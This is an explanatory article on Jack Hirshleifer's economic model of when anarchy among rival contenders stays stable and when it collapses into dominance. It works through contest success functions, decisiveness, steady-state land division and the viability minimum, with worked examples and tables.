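# Hirshleifer's conditions for stable anarchy and for collapse into a single dominant power

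## What Hirshleifer meant by anarchy

Anarchy, in the economics of conflict, is a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without any authority regulating them. Rivals sometimes hold one another off for centuries, as states have done, and sometimes one of them takes control of nearly all the resources. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, a 1995 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the American economist Jack Hirshleifer (1925–2005) tried to work out when to expect each outcome. He argued that the outcome depends on how much a contender gains from greater fighting effort, and on whether contenders can support themselves while guarding against one another.

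Hirshleifer took his doctorate at Harvard, worked from 1949 to 1955 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1958. He became known for his work on investment and the economics of information. In a tribute on UCLA's memorial page, *Jack Hirshleifer*, David Levine traces his lifelong interest in conflict to his early work on war damage, though he wrote most of his work on the subject late in his career. Tomas Rangil (2011), in *Conflict as a "Normal Economic Activity"*, describes how exchanges with game theorists and with sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by evolution, led Hirshleifer to rework the standard picture of the rational, self-interested person so that it could account for conflict. This is why one of his articles for economists discusses male elephant seals alongside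 nation states.

### Economists on theft and war before 1995

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating goods others have produced. For most of the next seventy years, economists studied production. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of his essays on conflict, complains that the word "war" does not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, for decades a leading textbook.

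*Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo with building the first model that allowed for both activities, in 1954. Haavelmo gave it only a few pages, and other economists ignored it for decades. The subject came back by a different route in 1972, when Winston Bush organised weekly workshops on life without government at the Center for Study of Public Choice, whose members applied economic reasoning to politics. One participant, James Buchanan, later recalled that they asked whether anyone could define "something like an anarchistic equilibrium". *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham 2009) summarises Bush's answer, a mathematical model in which each person can respect a neighbour's property or prey on it. People put so much into predation that everyone ends up worse off. Bush and Lawrence Mayer extended the model in 1974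 and called the point where this mutual stealing settles a "natural equilibrium".

Most of the workshop's members thought that anarchy would be poor and nasty, and some thought that it would not last. Gordon Tullock argued that those with a talent for force would overpower the weak and impose a government. The philosopher Robert Nozick, working outside the group, described a more peaceful process with a similar result in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his account, private protection firms compete for clients until one becomes dominant and gradually turns into a minimal state. These arguments explain how a ruler might emerge, but they are less useful for explaining cases where none has, most obviously the system of states.

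In a 1985 article, according to the notes on UCLA's page, Hirshleifer proposed that returns to military force first increase with size and then diminish, which would explain why a single army prevails inside each state while the world still has many states. In *The analytics of continuing conflict* (1988) he treated production and appropriation as equally normal ways of earning an income, each of which people pursue as far as it is profitable. In 1991 he argued that peace is more likely when the decisiveness of conflict is low, that is, when an advantage in effort yields only a modest advantage in results. He circulated *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* as a UCLA working paper in 1992 and published it in 1995. Bush and Tullock had mostly asked how well or badly people would live without a government, whereas Hirshleifer asked what would have to be true of fighting and incomes for anarchy to persist.

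### Anarchy, amorphy and hierarchy

Hirshleifer opens *Anarchy and its breakdown* with five examples of anarchy: international struggles over global resources, gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, the contest between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animals defending territory, and male elephant seals fighting over groups of females. In each, those who hold something valuable, whether land, a market for illegal liquor, gold-bearing ground or access to mates, keep it only as long as they can defend it.

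Chicago had a government and a police force, but bootleggers could hardly go to court over who owned a sales territory, so they had no authority above them in those disputes. Anarchy in this sense is a relation between particular contenders over particular resources, so the same people can be in anarchy in some dealings and not in others. Members of a gang may obey their boss, for example, but have nobody to appeal to in a dispute with a rival gang. Hirshleifer likewise observes that human associations, from primitive tribes to modern nation states, have some form of law internally, while their dealings with one another remain mainly anarchic.

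"Anarchy is not chaos," Hirshleifer writes. He calls it a spontaneous order, a term the economist Friedrich Hayek used for regular patterns that arise from many separate decisions without anyone designing them. For example, two birds with neighboring territories can keep a stable boundary without a treaty or a judge, because each knows roughly where the other will attack and would risk too much by pushing further. Hirshleifer claims only that anarchic systems can have this kind of regularity, since some environments cannot sustain it.

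Hirshleifer also distinguishes anarchy from *amorphy*, or absence of form, though ordinary speech lumps the two together. Amorphy is his term for what A. J. Nicholson named "scramble" competition in 1954, in which each animal takes what food or space it can as fast as it can. In the other kind of competition that biologists recognise, animals keep rivals away from the resource. Parker (2000) reports in *Scramble in behaviour and ecology* that this distinction has received wide attention in both ecology and the study of behaviour. Hirshleifer's example of amorphy is fish in the open sea. The food there drifts and scatters so much that the fish have nothing to hold, so none of them spends effort defending a territory. They still compete, since food that one fish eats is gone for the rest.

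*Hierarchy*, at the other end, is an order in which one actor or group rules the others. Anarchy can break down into either amorphy or a more organised system such as hierarchy. Hierarchy differs from *dominance*, the outcome in which one actor controls all or nearly all of the contested resources. A conqueror who drives everyone else off the land is dominant but has nobody left to rule, while a king may rule and tax his subjects but leave them in possession of their farms. In practice the two often occur together, and a dominant contender is well placed to start giving orders.

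### Producing, fighting and the odds of winning

In Hirshleifer's kind of anarchy, every contender divides its resources (people, land, equipment) between producing something useful and fighting to acquire or defend resources. Economists call this choice guns versus butter, with butter standing for everything that people consume. The share of its resources that a contender puts into fighting is its *fighting intensity*, written *f*. Walls, sentries and standing armies count as fighting because they use up resources that could have produced something, so *f* can be high even without a battle.

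To know how much fighting effort is worthwhile, a contender needs to know what the effort buys. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most common version is the ratio form. If two sides make fighting efforts $F_1$ and $F_2$, the first side's share is

$$p_1 = \frac{F_1^m}{F_1^m + F_2^m}$$

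and the other side gets the rest. Equal efforts give equal shares whatever the value of *m*. When efforts differ, the exponent *m*, called the *decisiveness* of conflict, sets how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in results.

If one side makes an effort of 2 and the other an effort of 1, they divide the prize 59:41 when *m* = 0.5, so the extra effort brings a fairly small reward. When *m* = 1 they divide it 67:33, in proportion to effort, and when *m* = 2 they divide it 80:20.

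The exponent also governs *diminishing returns*, the tendency of each further unit of effort to bring less than the one before. If the opponent's effort is again fixed at 1 and the other side starts from nothing, then with *m* = 0.5 its first half-unit of effort wins 41 percent of the prize and the next half-unit only 9 percent more. Adding effort soon gains little. With *m* = 2 the first half-unit wins 20 percent and the next 30, so a larger force wins more per unit of effort than a small one, at least until it matches the enemy's.

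The value of *m* depends mostly on the technology and organisation of fighting. Skaperdas suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War in the seventeenth century correspond to a higher value than the feudal levies of medieval Europe, though he offers this as an illustration, without measurements. Some versions of the formula add a separate term for a built-in advantage, which Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) use in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* to represent better weapons or favourable geography. This term would include the effect of a mountain range that helps the defender, which would shift the shares even when both sides try equally hard.

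### When a division lasts

How much one side should devote to fighting depends on how much the other side devotes to it, so the two choices have to be worked out together. The usual tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each participant, where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

A numerical version of the guns-and-butter model that Skaperdas uses to introduce the subject shows how this works. Two countries have 90 units of resources each. A unit makes either one gun or one unit of butter, the ratio formula with *m* = 0.5 decides how the countries divide all the butter, and each country wants as much butter as it can get. If neither armed, each would have 90 units of butter. But a single gun would capture everything from an unarmed neighbour, so neither can safely stay unarmed. In equilibrium, each puts 30 units into guns and 60 into butter, and ends up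 with 60 units of butter. A country that moved alone from 30 guns to 40 would finish with about 59, because its larger share would not make up for the butter it had stopped producing. Cutting back to 20 guns would leave it with about 58. Neither has a reason to change, although each uses a third of its resources to guard against the other. A stable arrangement can therefore be wasteful, and Hirshleifer's question about whether anarchy lasts is separate from whether it is desirable.

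Economists often build stability into such models. Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that authors typically assume *m* is no greater than 1, because this ensures an equilibrium in which each side makes one definite choice instead of randomising. Hirshleifer leaves the size of *m* open because he wants to know what happens to the contenders when it is too large.

Hirshleifer's setting also differs from the guns-and-butter example in what is fought over. The two countries in that example divide a stock of butter once, whereas his contenders fight repeatedly over the resource base itself, the land or hunting ground that supports both their production and their fighting. Whoever gains ground has more to fight with afterwards. So each side must be content with its present choice, and the division of resources must also be a *steady state*, one that reproduces itself from one round to the next. Suppose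 two tribes hold 60 and 40 percent of a valley. The division is a steady state if the fighting those holdings support leaves them again with 60 and 40 percent. If it leaves them with 65 and 35, the next round starts from that new division.

Even a division that reproduces itself may leave an actor too poor to survive. Hirshleifer includes a *viability minimum*, written *y*, the income below which an actor cannot survive as an independent contender. For an animal it might be the food needed to get through a winter, and for a small state the revenue needed to feed its population and soldiers. The economist Kenneth Boulding had earlier examined at length, in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), when a party to a conflict can guarantee its own survival. In the example of the two countries, neither could survive if the viability minimum were 65, because arming against each other reduces each country's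 income from 90 to 60.

Hirshleifer sets two conditions for anarchy to be sustainable. Additional fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, which in the formula means that *m* is sufficiently low, and every contender's income must exceed the viability minimum *y*.

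## The first condition: fighting must not be too decisive

A contender that wins land can support a larger army, and a larger army can win more land. Whether anarchy lasts depends on whether repeated fighting shrinks or widens a contender's lead. Suppose one tribe holds twice as much land as its neighbour and both put the same fraction of their resources into fighting. The first tribe's army is then twice as large, and under the ratio formula it holds $2^m$ times as much land as its neighbour after the next round. Its lead shrinks to 1.41 times as much land if *m* = 0.5 but grows to 2.83 times if *m* = 1.5, and the following round starts from that wider gap.

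### Land, armies and the steady state

In the simplest version of the model, two sides hold amounts $R_1$ and $R_2$ of a fixed stock of resources, such as the land of a valley. *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (Dowd 1997), a comment on Hirshleifer's article, quotes the article's description of anarchy as a struggle over "durable resources". Land is durable in the sense that a side can still use what it wins in one round during the next.

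In each round, side 1 spends the fraction $f_1$ of its resources on fighting, so that its army has size $F_1 = f_1R_1$. Each unit that it does not spend on fighting produces one unit of income, which the side keeps and consumes. Side 2 does the same with its own fraction $f_2$. The armies then redivide the land according to the ratio formula, so the new holdings $R_1'$ and $R_2'$ satisfy

$$\frac{R_1'}{R_2'} = \left(\frac{f_1R_1}{f_2R_2}\right)^m$$

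Fighting uses up resources here but destroys no land, and both sides are equally good at farming and at war.

This works only if the formula gives each side's share of the land. Economists also use the formula to give each side's chance of winning everything, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) do in *Economics of Conflict*. But if a single battle gave the winner the whole valley, anarchy would end after one round, whatever the value of *m*. The steady-state model better fits a long border where the two sides fight over many fields and each wins some.

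In a steady state the ratio of holdings comes out of the fighting as it went in. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two shares of the land, this means

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^m$$

Dividing both sides by $(p_1/p_2)^m$ and then taking the root of order $1-m$ gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{m/(1-m)}$$

For example, suppose *m* = 0.5 and the tribes hold 60 and 40 percent of the valley. If the larger tribe spends 30 percent of its resources on fighting and the smaller one 20 percent, their armies have sizes 18 and 8. The ratio of the armies is 2.25, and its square root is 1.5, the same as the ratio of 60 to 40, so the division of land doesn't change. If the smaller tribe also spent 30 percent, the armies would be 18 and 12, and the division would move to about 55:45 in the next round and closer to equality after that.

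The final division of the land depends on the two fighting intensities and *m*, but not on the starting division or the size of the valley. The exponent $m/(1-m)$ acts as a long-run decisiveness and rises quickly, from 1 when *m* = 0.5 to 3 when *m* = 0.75 and 9 when *m* = 0.9. If one side puts 22 percent of its resources into fighting and the other puts in 20 percent, the first side ends up with 52 percent of the land when *m* = 0.5, 57 percent when *m* = 0.75 and 70 percent when *m* = 0.9.

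### Why the limit is exactly one

Logarithms make it easier to follow the path towards the steady state. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the resource ratio $R_1/R_2$, and let $g$ be the logarithm of the ratio of intensities $f_1/f_2$. Each is zero when the two sides are equal and positive when side 1 is ahead. Raising a number to the power *m* multiplies its logarithm by *m*, so the rule for redividing the land becomes

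$$x_{t+1} = m\,(x_t + g)$$

where $t$ counts the rounds. If both sides fight with the same intensity, $g$ is zero and every round simply multiplies $x$ by *m*.

If a leader starts with 55 percent of the land and its rival with 45, the ratio of their holdings is 1.22. When *m* = 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.11 after one round and 1.05 after two. When *m* = 1.5, it rises to 1.35, then 1.57, and reaches about 31 after seven rounds, when the leader holds about 97 percent of the land. The table shows the leader's share in percent.

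| Rounds fought | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.9 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 50.6 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 55.0 | 82.1 |
| 7 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 96.9 |

The same argument covers sides that fight with different intensities. The steady state is then $x^* = mg/(1-m)$, which is the earlier formula in logarithms. Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides of the rule gives

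$$x_{t+1} - x^* = m\,(x_t - x^*)$$

so every round multiplies the distance from the steady state by *m*. If *m* is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero from any starting point at which both sides still hold some land. If *m* is above 1, the distance grows, and even a tiny departure from the steady state eventually takes one side close to total control. This proves that a stable balance requires *m* to be below 1.

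The same limit appears when one side permanently raises its intensity by 1 percent while its rival changes nothing. The ratio of its holdings to its rival's rises by about *m* percent in the first round. The extra land supports a larger army, which adds another $m^2$ percent in the second round, then $m^3$ percent in the third, and so on. For *m* below 1, these gains add up to $m/(1-m)$ percent. When *m* = 0.9, the first round brings 0.9 percent and the whole series brings 9 percent, so nine-tenths of the total gain comes from land that earlier gains helped to win. When *m* is 1 or more, each later gain is at least as large as the first, so the sum grows without bound.

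When *m* is exactly 1, a side that fights with the same intensity as its rival keeps whatever it has. This balance is fragile, because a side that spends 22 percent of its resources on fighting against its rival's 20 percent multiplies the ratio of its holdings to its rival's by 1.1 each round. Starting from an equal division, it would hold 97 percent of the valley after 37 rounds.

When *m* is above 1, the equation for the steady state still has a solution, but the solution is a tipping point. Suppose *m* = 2, and one tribe spends 40 percent of its resources on fighting while its neighbour spends 20 percent. In the steady state, the more warlike tribe holds only 20 percent of the land. Its army is then half the size of its neighbour's, so the contest again leaves it with a quarter as much land as its neighbour. If the tribe starts with 21 percent instead, it holds 93 percent after six rounds,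 and if it starts with 19 percent, it holds less than 1 percent.

Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, describes this as an abrupt breakdown of combined fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model when decisiveness is above one. The valley's final outcome changes abruptly at *m* = 1, but the speed of the movement changes smoothly. After ten rounds, a leader that started with 55 percent has 54.5 percent when *m* = 0.99 and 55.5 percent when *m* = 1.01. An observer of those ten rounds would have trouble telling the two cases apart, although in the first the rivals are drifting back to equality and in the second the leader will hold 97 percent after roughly 290 rounds. A long period of apparent balance is therefore weak evidence that *m* is below 1, unless the observer also knows how often the contenders redivide their resources.

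Accidents outside the model, such as failed harvests and lucky raids, also move $x$ up or down. When *m* is below 1, each round removes part of the effect of earlier accidents. If independent accidents of similar size strike in every round, $x$ typically strays from its steady state by about 1.2 times the size of one accident when *m* = 0.5, and by about 2.3 times when *m* = 0.9. When *m* = 1, the effects accumulate without fading, and one of two evenly matched rivals eventually loses nearly everything.

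Luck inside the fighting has a different effect, because *m* partly measures it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a derivation by Jia (2005) in which a random factor multiplies each side's weapons and the side with the larger result wins. If the random factor has a suitable distribution, this produces the ratio formula, and a higher *m* corresponds to less randomness. When *m* is low, the larger army often loses engagements it would be expected to win, which protects the smaller side and keeps a lead in land from growing.

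### How much the rivals spend on fighting

So far the fighting intensities have been taken as given, but each contender chooses its own. In the steady-state model, a contender picks an intensity to maintain and judges it by the income it will have once the division of land has settled.

The calculation works for any number of rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that under the ratio formula the outcome between any two parties depends only on the weapons those two hold, and third parties do not affect it. The steady-state equation for two sides therefore holds for every pair among *N* rivals. Writing $k$ for $m/(1-m)$, the share of rival $i$ is

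$$p_i = \frac{f_i^k}{f_1^k + f_2^k + \dots + f_N^k}$$

This is the original contest formula with intensities in place of armies and $k$ in place of $m$. If the whole valley contains $R$ units of resources, rival $i$'s income is $(1-f_i)\,p_iR$.

Suppose the rival raises its intensity by 1 percent, for example from 20 percent of its resources to 20.2. Its share of the land rises by $k(1-p_i)$ percent. The factor $1-p_i$ is there because a contender can gain only land that others hold, so a large holder has less to win. At the same time, the fraction of its resources left for production falls by $f_i/(1-f_i)$ percent. The rival stops raising its intensity when the gain and the loss are equal:

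$$k(1-p_i) = \frac{f_i}{1-f_i}$$

If all *N* rivals are alike, each holds the share $1/N$. Putting this into the equation and solving for the common intensity gives

$$f = \frac{m(N-1)}{N-m}$$

For two rivals, the equilibrium intensity is $m/(2-m)$. With $m$ = 0.5, each spends a third of its resources on fighting. In a valley of 100 units, each holds 50 and has an income of 33.3. If one tribe alone raised its intensity to 40 percent, it would gain land, but its income would fall to 32.7. If it alone cut its intensity to 25 percent, its income would fall to 32.1. The table gives the equilibrium intensity for other cases, in percent.

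| Decisiveness | 2 rivals | 3 rivals | 5 rivals | 10 rivals | Very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.25 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 33 | 40 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| *m* = 0.75 | 60 | 67 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| *m* = 0.9 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 89 | 90 |

Adding rivals raises the intensity, the share of resources spent on fighting, but never above the decisiveness parameter *m*. Decisiveness has a much larger effect. Two rivals spend 14 percent of their resources on fighting when *m* = 0.25 and 82 percent when *m* = 0.9. As *m* approaches 1, the intensity approaches 100 percent for any number of rivals, and production falls toward zero.

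Hirshleifer's proof requires only that decisiveness, *m*, be below 1, but he asks for "strongly diminishing returns" and a decisiveness that is "sufficiently low" because a balance can be stable and still leave rivals with too little to live on. At *m* = 0.95 the balance is stable, but two rivals would spend about 90 percent of their resources on fighting, and few real contenders could live on the rest. Low decisiveness keeps the balance stable and leaves rivals with an income, which matters for the second condition.

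Both tribes would be better off if neither fought, since each would then have an income of 50 instead of 33.3. Hirshleifer says in a footnote, which Dowd quotes, that everyone could gain from an agreed peace but that anarchy has no superior authority to enforce one. Dowd objects that rivals can sometimes enforce agreements themselves. He accepts Hirshleifer's analysis of contenders who do settle disputes by force, and agrees that such orders tend to be fragile.

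A stable balance can also be very uneven. Suppose that a built-in advantage of the kind Skaperdas and Vaidya describe gives one side 60 percent of the prize when both make the same effort. In the steady-state model the advantage compounds, because the land it brings supports a larger army, which has the same advantage. If the two sides kept fighting with equal intensity, the favoured side would end up with 69 percent of the valley when *m* = 0.5 and 98 percent when *m* = 0.9.

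But the favoured side would not choose to fight that hard. It already holds most of the land and has less to win, so it does better by moving some of its resources into production. Once each side has chosen its best intensity, the division is about 62:38 when *m* = 0.5 and 79:21 when *m* = 0.9. In the second case the favoured side spends about 65 percent of its resources on fighting and the weaker side about 88 percent. The weaker side survives by spending this much, but it would be the first to fail if contenders needed more than a very small income.

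### The difference that feedback makes

Most models of conflict have no such limit, because their contenders fight only once and do not carry their winnings forward. The simplest ones describe *rent-seeking*, in which people spend money to win a privilege such as an exclusive licence. In an earlier note on contest formulas, Hirshleifer complained that this literature generally ignored the other uses of competitors' resources. He also observed that it treated the value of the prize as given, whereas a fuller model would let it depend on what the competitors do. It does in the guns-and-butter model, where countries that build more guns have less butter to fight over. Hirshleifer's 1995 model also makes a contender's capacity to fight in one round depend on what it won in the round before.

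The comparison is easiest with two equal countries in Skaperdas's one-shot model, where the countries pool their butter and divide it according to their guns. If one country builds 1 percent more guns, its share rises by *m*/2 percent. The total amount of butter falls by $f/(2(1-f))$ percent, where the 2 appears because the other country's output has not changed. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives $m = f/(1-f)$, and so

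$$f = \frac{m}{1+m}$$

This is the one-third that each country spent on guns in the earlier example, where *m* was 0.5. The table compares this formula with the steady-state formula for two rivals, again in percent of resources.

| Decisiveness | One-shot guns and butter, *m*/(1+*m*) | Steady state, *m*/(2−*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.25 | 20 | 14 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 33 | 33 |
| *m* = 0.75 | 43 | 60 |
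| *m* = 0.9 | 47 | 82 |
| *m* = 1.5 | 60 | no stable balance |
| *m* = 2 | 67 | no stable balance |

Nothing special happens in the one-shot model at *m* = 1. Skaperdas notes that a higher *m* always means more guns and less butter in this model, but two countries can each put 60 or 67 percent of their resources into guns and have no reason to change.

The two models give the same answer at *m* = 0.5 only because two differences between them happen to cancel there. In the one-shot model, all the butter is contested, so a country that makes one unit less loses only half a unit itself. In the steady-state model, each side keeps what it produces, so it gives up more butter to make guns, but any land it wins helps it win more. This second effect grows with *m* and outweighs the first above 0.5.

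If the two tribes in the valley started out equal and looked only one round ahead, each would use $m$ in its calculation instead of $k$, and would spend $m/(2+m)$ of its resources on fighting. When $m = 0.9$, this is 31 percent. Taking all later rounds into account raises it to 82 percent, and the difference is the effect of feedback.

Pooling has a larger effect when there are more rivals. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, points out that a new participant in a model with production adds to the total to be divided. In the one-shot model this gives everyone else more to take, while each producer can expect to keep a smaller fraction of its own output. With *m* = 0.5, ten equal countries would each spend 82 percent of their resources on guns in the one-shot model and 47 percent in the steady-state model, so the steady-state model is not always the more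 violent of the two.

The models differ most on the effect of a head start. Skaperdas shows that in his basic model a country's initial resources have almost no effect on its power. Suppose that two equally productive countries start with 99 and 81 units (a ratio of 55:45) and that *m* = 1.5. Each builds 54 guns, and they divide the remaining 72 units of butter equally. The richer country gains nothing from its extra resources because the poorer one spends a larger fraction of its own on guns. Skaperdas warns that under other assumptions, for example when the countries dislike risk, richer countries do tend to be more powerful.

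With the same starting ratio and *m*, and equal intensities, the leader in the valley holds 97 percent of the land after seven rounds. The smaller country saves itself by spending a larger fraction of its resources on fighting, but the smaller tribe cannot always do so. When *m* = 1.5, a tribe that has fallen to 3 percent of the land would need a fighting intensity about 3.2 times its rival's to stop losing land. If its rival spends more than about 31 percent of its resources on fighting, the tribe will keep losing land even if it gives up production entirely.

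One-shot models usually assume that *m* is at most 1. This assumption concerns what a contender does in a single contest and does not imply that the contest is stable when repeated. At *m* = 1, the assumption holds, but if one of two rivals fighting over land gained an advantage, nothing would return them to their earlier positions.

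## The second condition: every rival must earn enough to survive

Two tribes with a stable border may still have too little to live on, so Hirshleifer also requires each tribe's income to exceed the viability minimum *y*. This condition limits how many rivals a territory can support.

### How many rivals the valley can feed

If *N* equal rivals share a valley with *R* units of resources, each holds *R/N* and spends the fraction $f = m(N-1)/(N-m)$ on fighting. The fraction left for production is

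$$1-f = \frac{N(1-m)}{N-m}$$

Each unit of productive effort yields one unit of income, so each rival earns

$$Y = \frac{R}{N}(1-f) = \frac{R(1-m)}{N-m}$$

The largest number of rivals that can survive is the one at which this income has fallen to *y*. Setting $Y = y$ and solving for *N* gives

$$N = m + \frac{R(1-m)}{y}$$

Suppose the valley has 100 units of resources and a tribe needs an income of 5. Twenty tribes could live there if nobody had to fight, and the formula gives the same number at *m* = 0, where fighting achieves nothing. At *m* = 0.5 it gives 10.5, so ten tribes can survive. An eleventh would reduce everyone's income to 4.76.

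| Decisiveness | Value of the formula | Tribes that can survive | Fighting intensity (percent) | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.25 | 15.25 | 15 | 24 | 5.08 |
| *m* = 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 47 | 5.26 |
| *m* = 0.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 75 | 6.25 |
| *m* = 0.9 | 2.9 | 2 | 82 | 9.09 |
| *m* = 0.96 | 1.76 | fewer than two | | |

At *m* = 0.96, two tribes would each spend 92 percent of their resources on fighting and earn 3.85. Neither could earn enough to survive by changing only its own fighting intensity.

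Setting *N* = 2 in the formula shows that the condition fails once $m$ exceeds $(R-2y)/(R-y)$, which is about 0.95 here. Between 0.95 and 1 the border is stable, but the valley cannot feed two tribes. Both would go hungry while staying equal, whereas above 1 one side's lead would keep widening.

The result depends on how far ahead the tribes look. If they considered only the next round, they would spend less on fighting, and each would earn $R/(N+m(N-1))$. At *m* = 0.96, ten tribes could then survive, each spending 46 percent of its resources on fighting and earning 5.36.

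### Newcomers

If outsiders can enter the valley freely and fight and farm as well as the tribes already there, they will keep coming as long as one more tribe could earn at least 5. At *m* = 0.5, each tribe earns 33.3 if there are two, 20 if there are three, and 5.26 if there are ten. Firms enter a profitable industry in the same way, until little profit is left.

With free entry, low decisiveness therefore leads to more rivals and hardly makes them richer. Fifteen tribes at *m* = 0.25 earn slightly less each than ten tribes at *m* = 0.5. A crowded valley is also more vulnerable to bad luck. A harvest 6 percent below normal would push all ten tribes at *m* = 0.5 below the minimum, whereas two tribes at the same decisiveness could lose four-fifths of their harvest and survive.

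The number of tribes may stay below what the formula allows, because a newcomer may not survive its first rounds. Suppose nine tribes hold 11 units each, a newcomer holds 1, and all ten spend 47 percent of their resources on fighting. Since *m* is 0.5, the newcomer gains on the others every round, but until the sixth redivision of the land it earns less than the 5 it needs to survive. It would need savings or outside help to last that long.

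A newcomer to the valley brings no land, whereas a newcomer in the production model that Hausken compares with rent-seeking adds resources of its own. Incomes there still fall as participants arrive. With equal participants that each own *r* units of resources, income works out at

$$Y = \frac{r}{1+m(N-1)}$$

If each participant owns 20 units and needs an income of 5, seven can survive at *m* = 0.5, four at *m* = 1 and two at *m* = 2. The viability minimum therefore limits the number of rivals even in a one-shot model.

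### Richer land and diminishing returns

The size of the valley does not appear in the formula for fighting intensity. Doubling the land doubles each tribe's income if the number of tribes stays the same, and roughly doubles the number that can survive, from 10 to 20 at *m* = 0.5. More land also lets anarchy survive at higher decisiveness. Two tribes together need at least $y(2-m)/(1-m)$ units of resources, which is 15 at *m* = 0.5, 55 at *m* = 0.9 and 130 at *m* = 0.96, and no amount of land is enough at *m* = 1.

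Poverty has the opposite effect. If the valley shrinks to 50 units, only five of the ten tribes can remain at *m* = 0.5. Fighting intensity falls slightly, from 47 to 44 percent, because there are fewer rivals. The tribes in this model only maximise their income, and their calculation does not change when income gets close to the minimum, whereas a real tribe facing starvation might well gamble everything on a raid.

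So far, production has brought constant returns: each unit of effort produces as much as the last. Often it does not, because a tenth worker on a field adds less than the first. A simple way to include this is to let a productive effort of *E* yield an income of $E^h$, with *h* below 1. The tribes' fighting intensities do not change, since whatever choice gives a tribe the largest *E* also gives it the largest $E^h$. But earning *y* now takes $y^{1/h}$ units of productive effort, and the number of survivors becomes

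$$N = m + \frac{R(1-m)}{y^{1/h}}$$

With *h* = 0.8, a tribe needs about 7.5 units of productive effort to earn 5, and at *m* = 0.5 the valley supports seven tribes, down from ten. Doubling the land raises each tribe's income by only 74 percent if the number of tribes is fixed. With free entry, it still nearly doubles the number of tribes, from seven to thirteen.

### When one side fights more cheaply

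If rivals are equal, they all fail to earn enough to survive at the same point, but one side often has better weapons, shorter supply lines or more experienced soldiers. Hausken, following Hirshleifer, writes each contender's budget as $R_i = a_iE_i + b_iF_i$, where $a_i$ is the amount of resources used by a unit of productive effort and $b_i$ the amount used by a unit of fighting effort. Suppose again that a unit of productive effort uses 1 unit of resources for both tribes, but that a unit of fighting effort uses only half as much for the first tribe as for the second.

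A tribe that spends the fraction $f_i$ of its resources on fighting now has an army of size $f_iR_i/b_i$. Putting this into the steady-state equation gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}\cdot\frac{f_1}{f_2}\right)^{m/(1-m)}$$

Spending 1 percent more on fighting still makes a tribe's army 1 percent larger, whatever a soldier costs. The condition for each tribe's best intensity is therefore the same as before:

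$$\frac{f_i}{1-f_i} = \frac{m}{1-m}\,(1-p_i)$$

The solution has no neat formula, but it is easy to find numerically. The table shows the result for a valley of 100 units when the first tribe's fighting costs half as much as the second's. All figures except the incomes are percentages.

| Decisiveness | Land of the stronger tribe | Intensity, stronger | Intensity, weaker | Income, stronger | Income, weaker |
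|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 60 | 28 | 38 | 43.1 | 24.8 |
| *m* = 0.8 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 37.9 | 6.1 |
| *m* = 0.9 | 87 | 55 | 89 | 39.4 | 1.5 |

At *m* = 0.9, two equal tribes each earn 9.1. If one of them needs only half the resources for the same fighting effort, the other's income falls to 1.5, far below the minimum of 5, and the stronger tribe is left with the valley. The weaker tribe's income drops below 5 once *m* passes about 0.82, whereas two equal tribes can survive up to about 0.95. Inequality therefore narrows the range of *m* in which anarchy can last, although the first condition, that *m* be below 1, stays the same.

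### The paradox of power

The weaker tribe puts more of its resources into fighting in every row of the table. Economists call this the *paradox of power*, Hirshleifer's phrase, because one would expect the stronger side to rely on force. It happens because the factor $1-p_i$ in the last equation is larger for the weaker tribe. Ten more units of land are a quarter more for a tribe with 40 but only a sixth more for a tribe with 60, so the weaker tribe is willing to give up more production to get them.

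According to a passage about Hirshleifer's work on UCLA's memorial page, conflict can become "an income-equalizing process". How much it equalises depends on why a tribe is weak. When *m* is below 1, a small initial holding does no lasting harm, but a permanent cost disadvantage does, though the weaker tribe partly makes up for it by fighting harder. If both tribes fought with the same intensity, the stronger would hold 67 percent of the land at *m* = 0.5 and 99.8 percent at *m* = 0.9. Because the weaker tribe fights harder, the stronger one holds 60 and 87 percent.

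Incomes are more unequal than land holdings, however, because the weaker tribe gives up some production on its land to hold it. At *m* = 0.9 the stronger tribe has about 6.5 times as much land and 26 times as much income.

The equation also shows when the extra effort is enough to keep the weaker tribe alive. Solving it for $1-f_i$ and multiplying by the tribe's land gives its income:

$$Y_i = \frac{p_iR}{1+\frac{m}{1-m}(1-p_i)}$$

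This is at least *y* when the tribe's share of the land satisfies

$$p_i \ge \frac{y}{R(1-m)+my}$$

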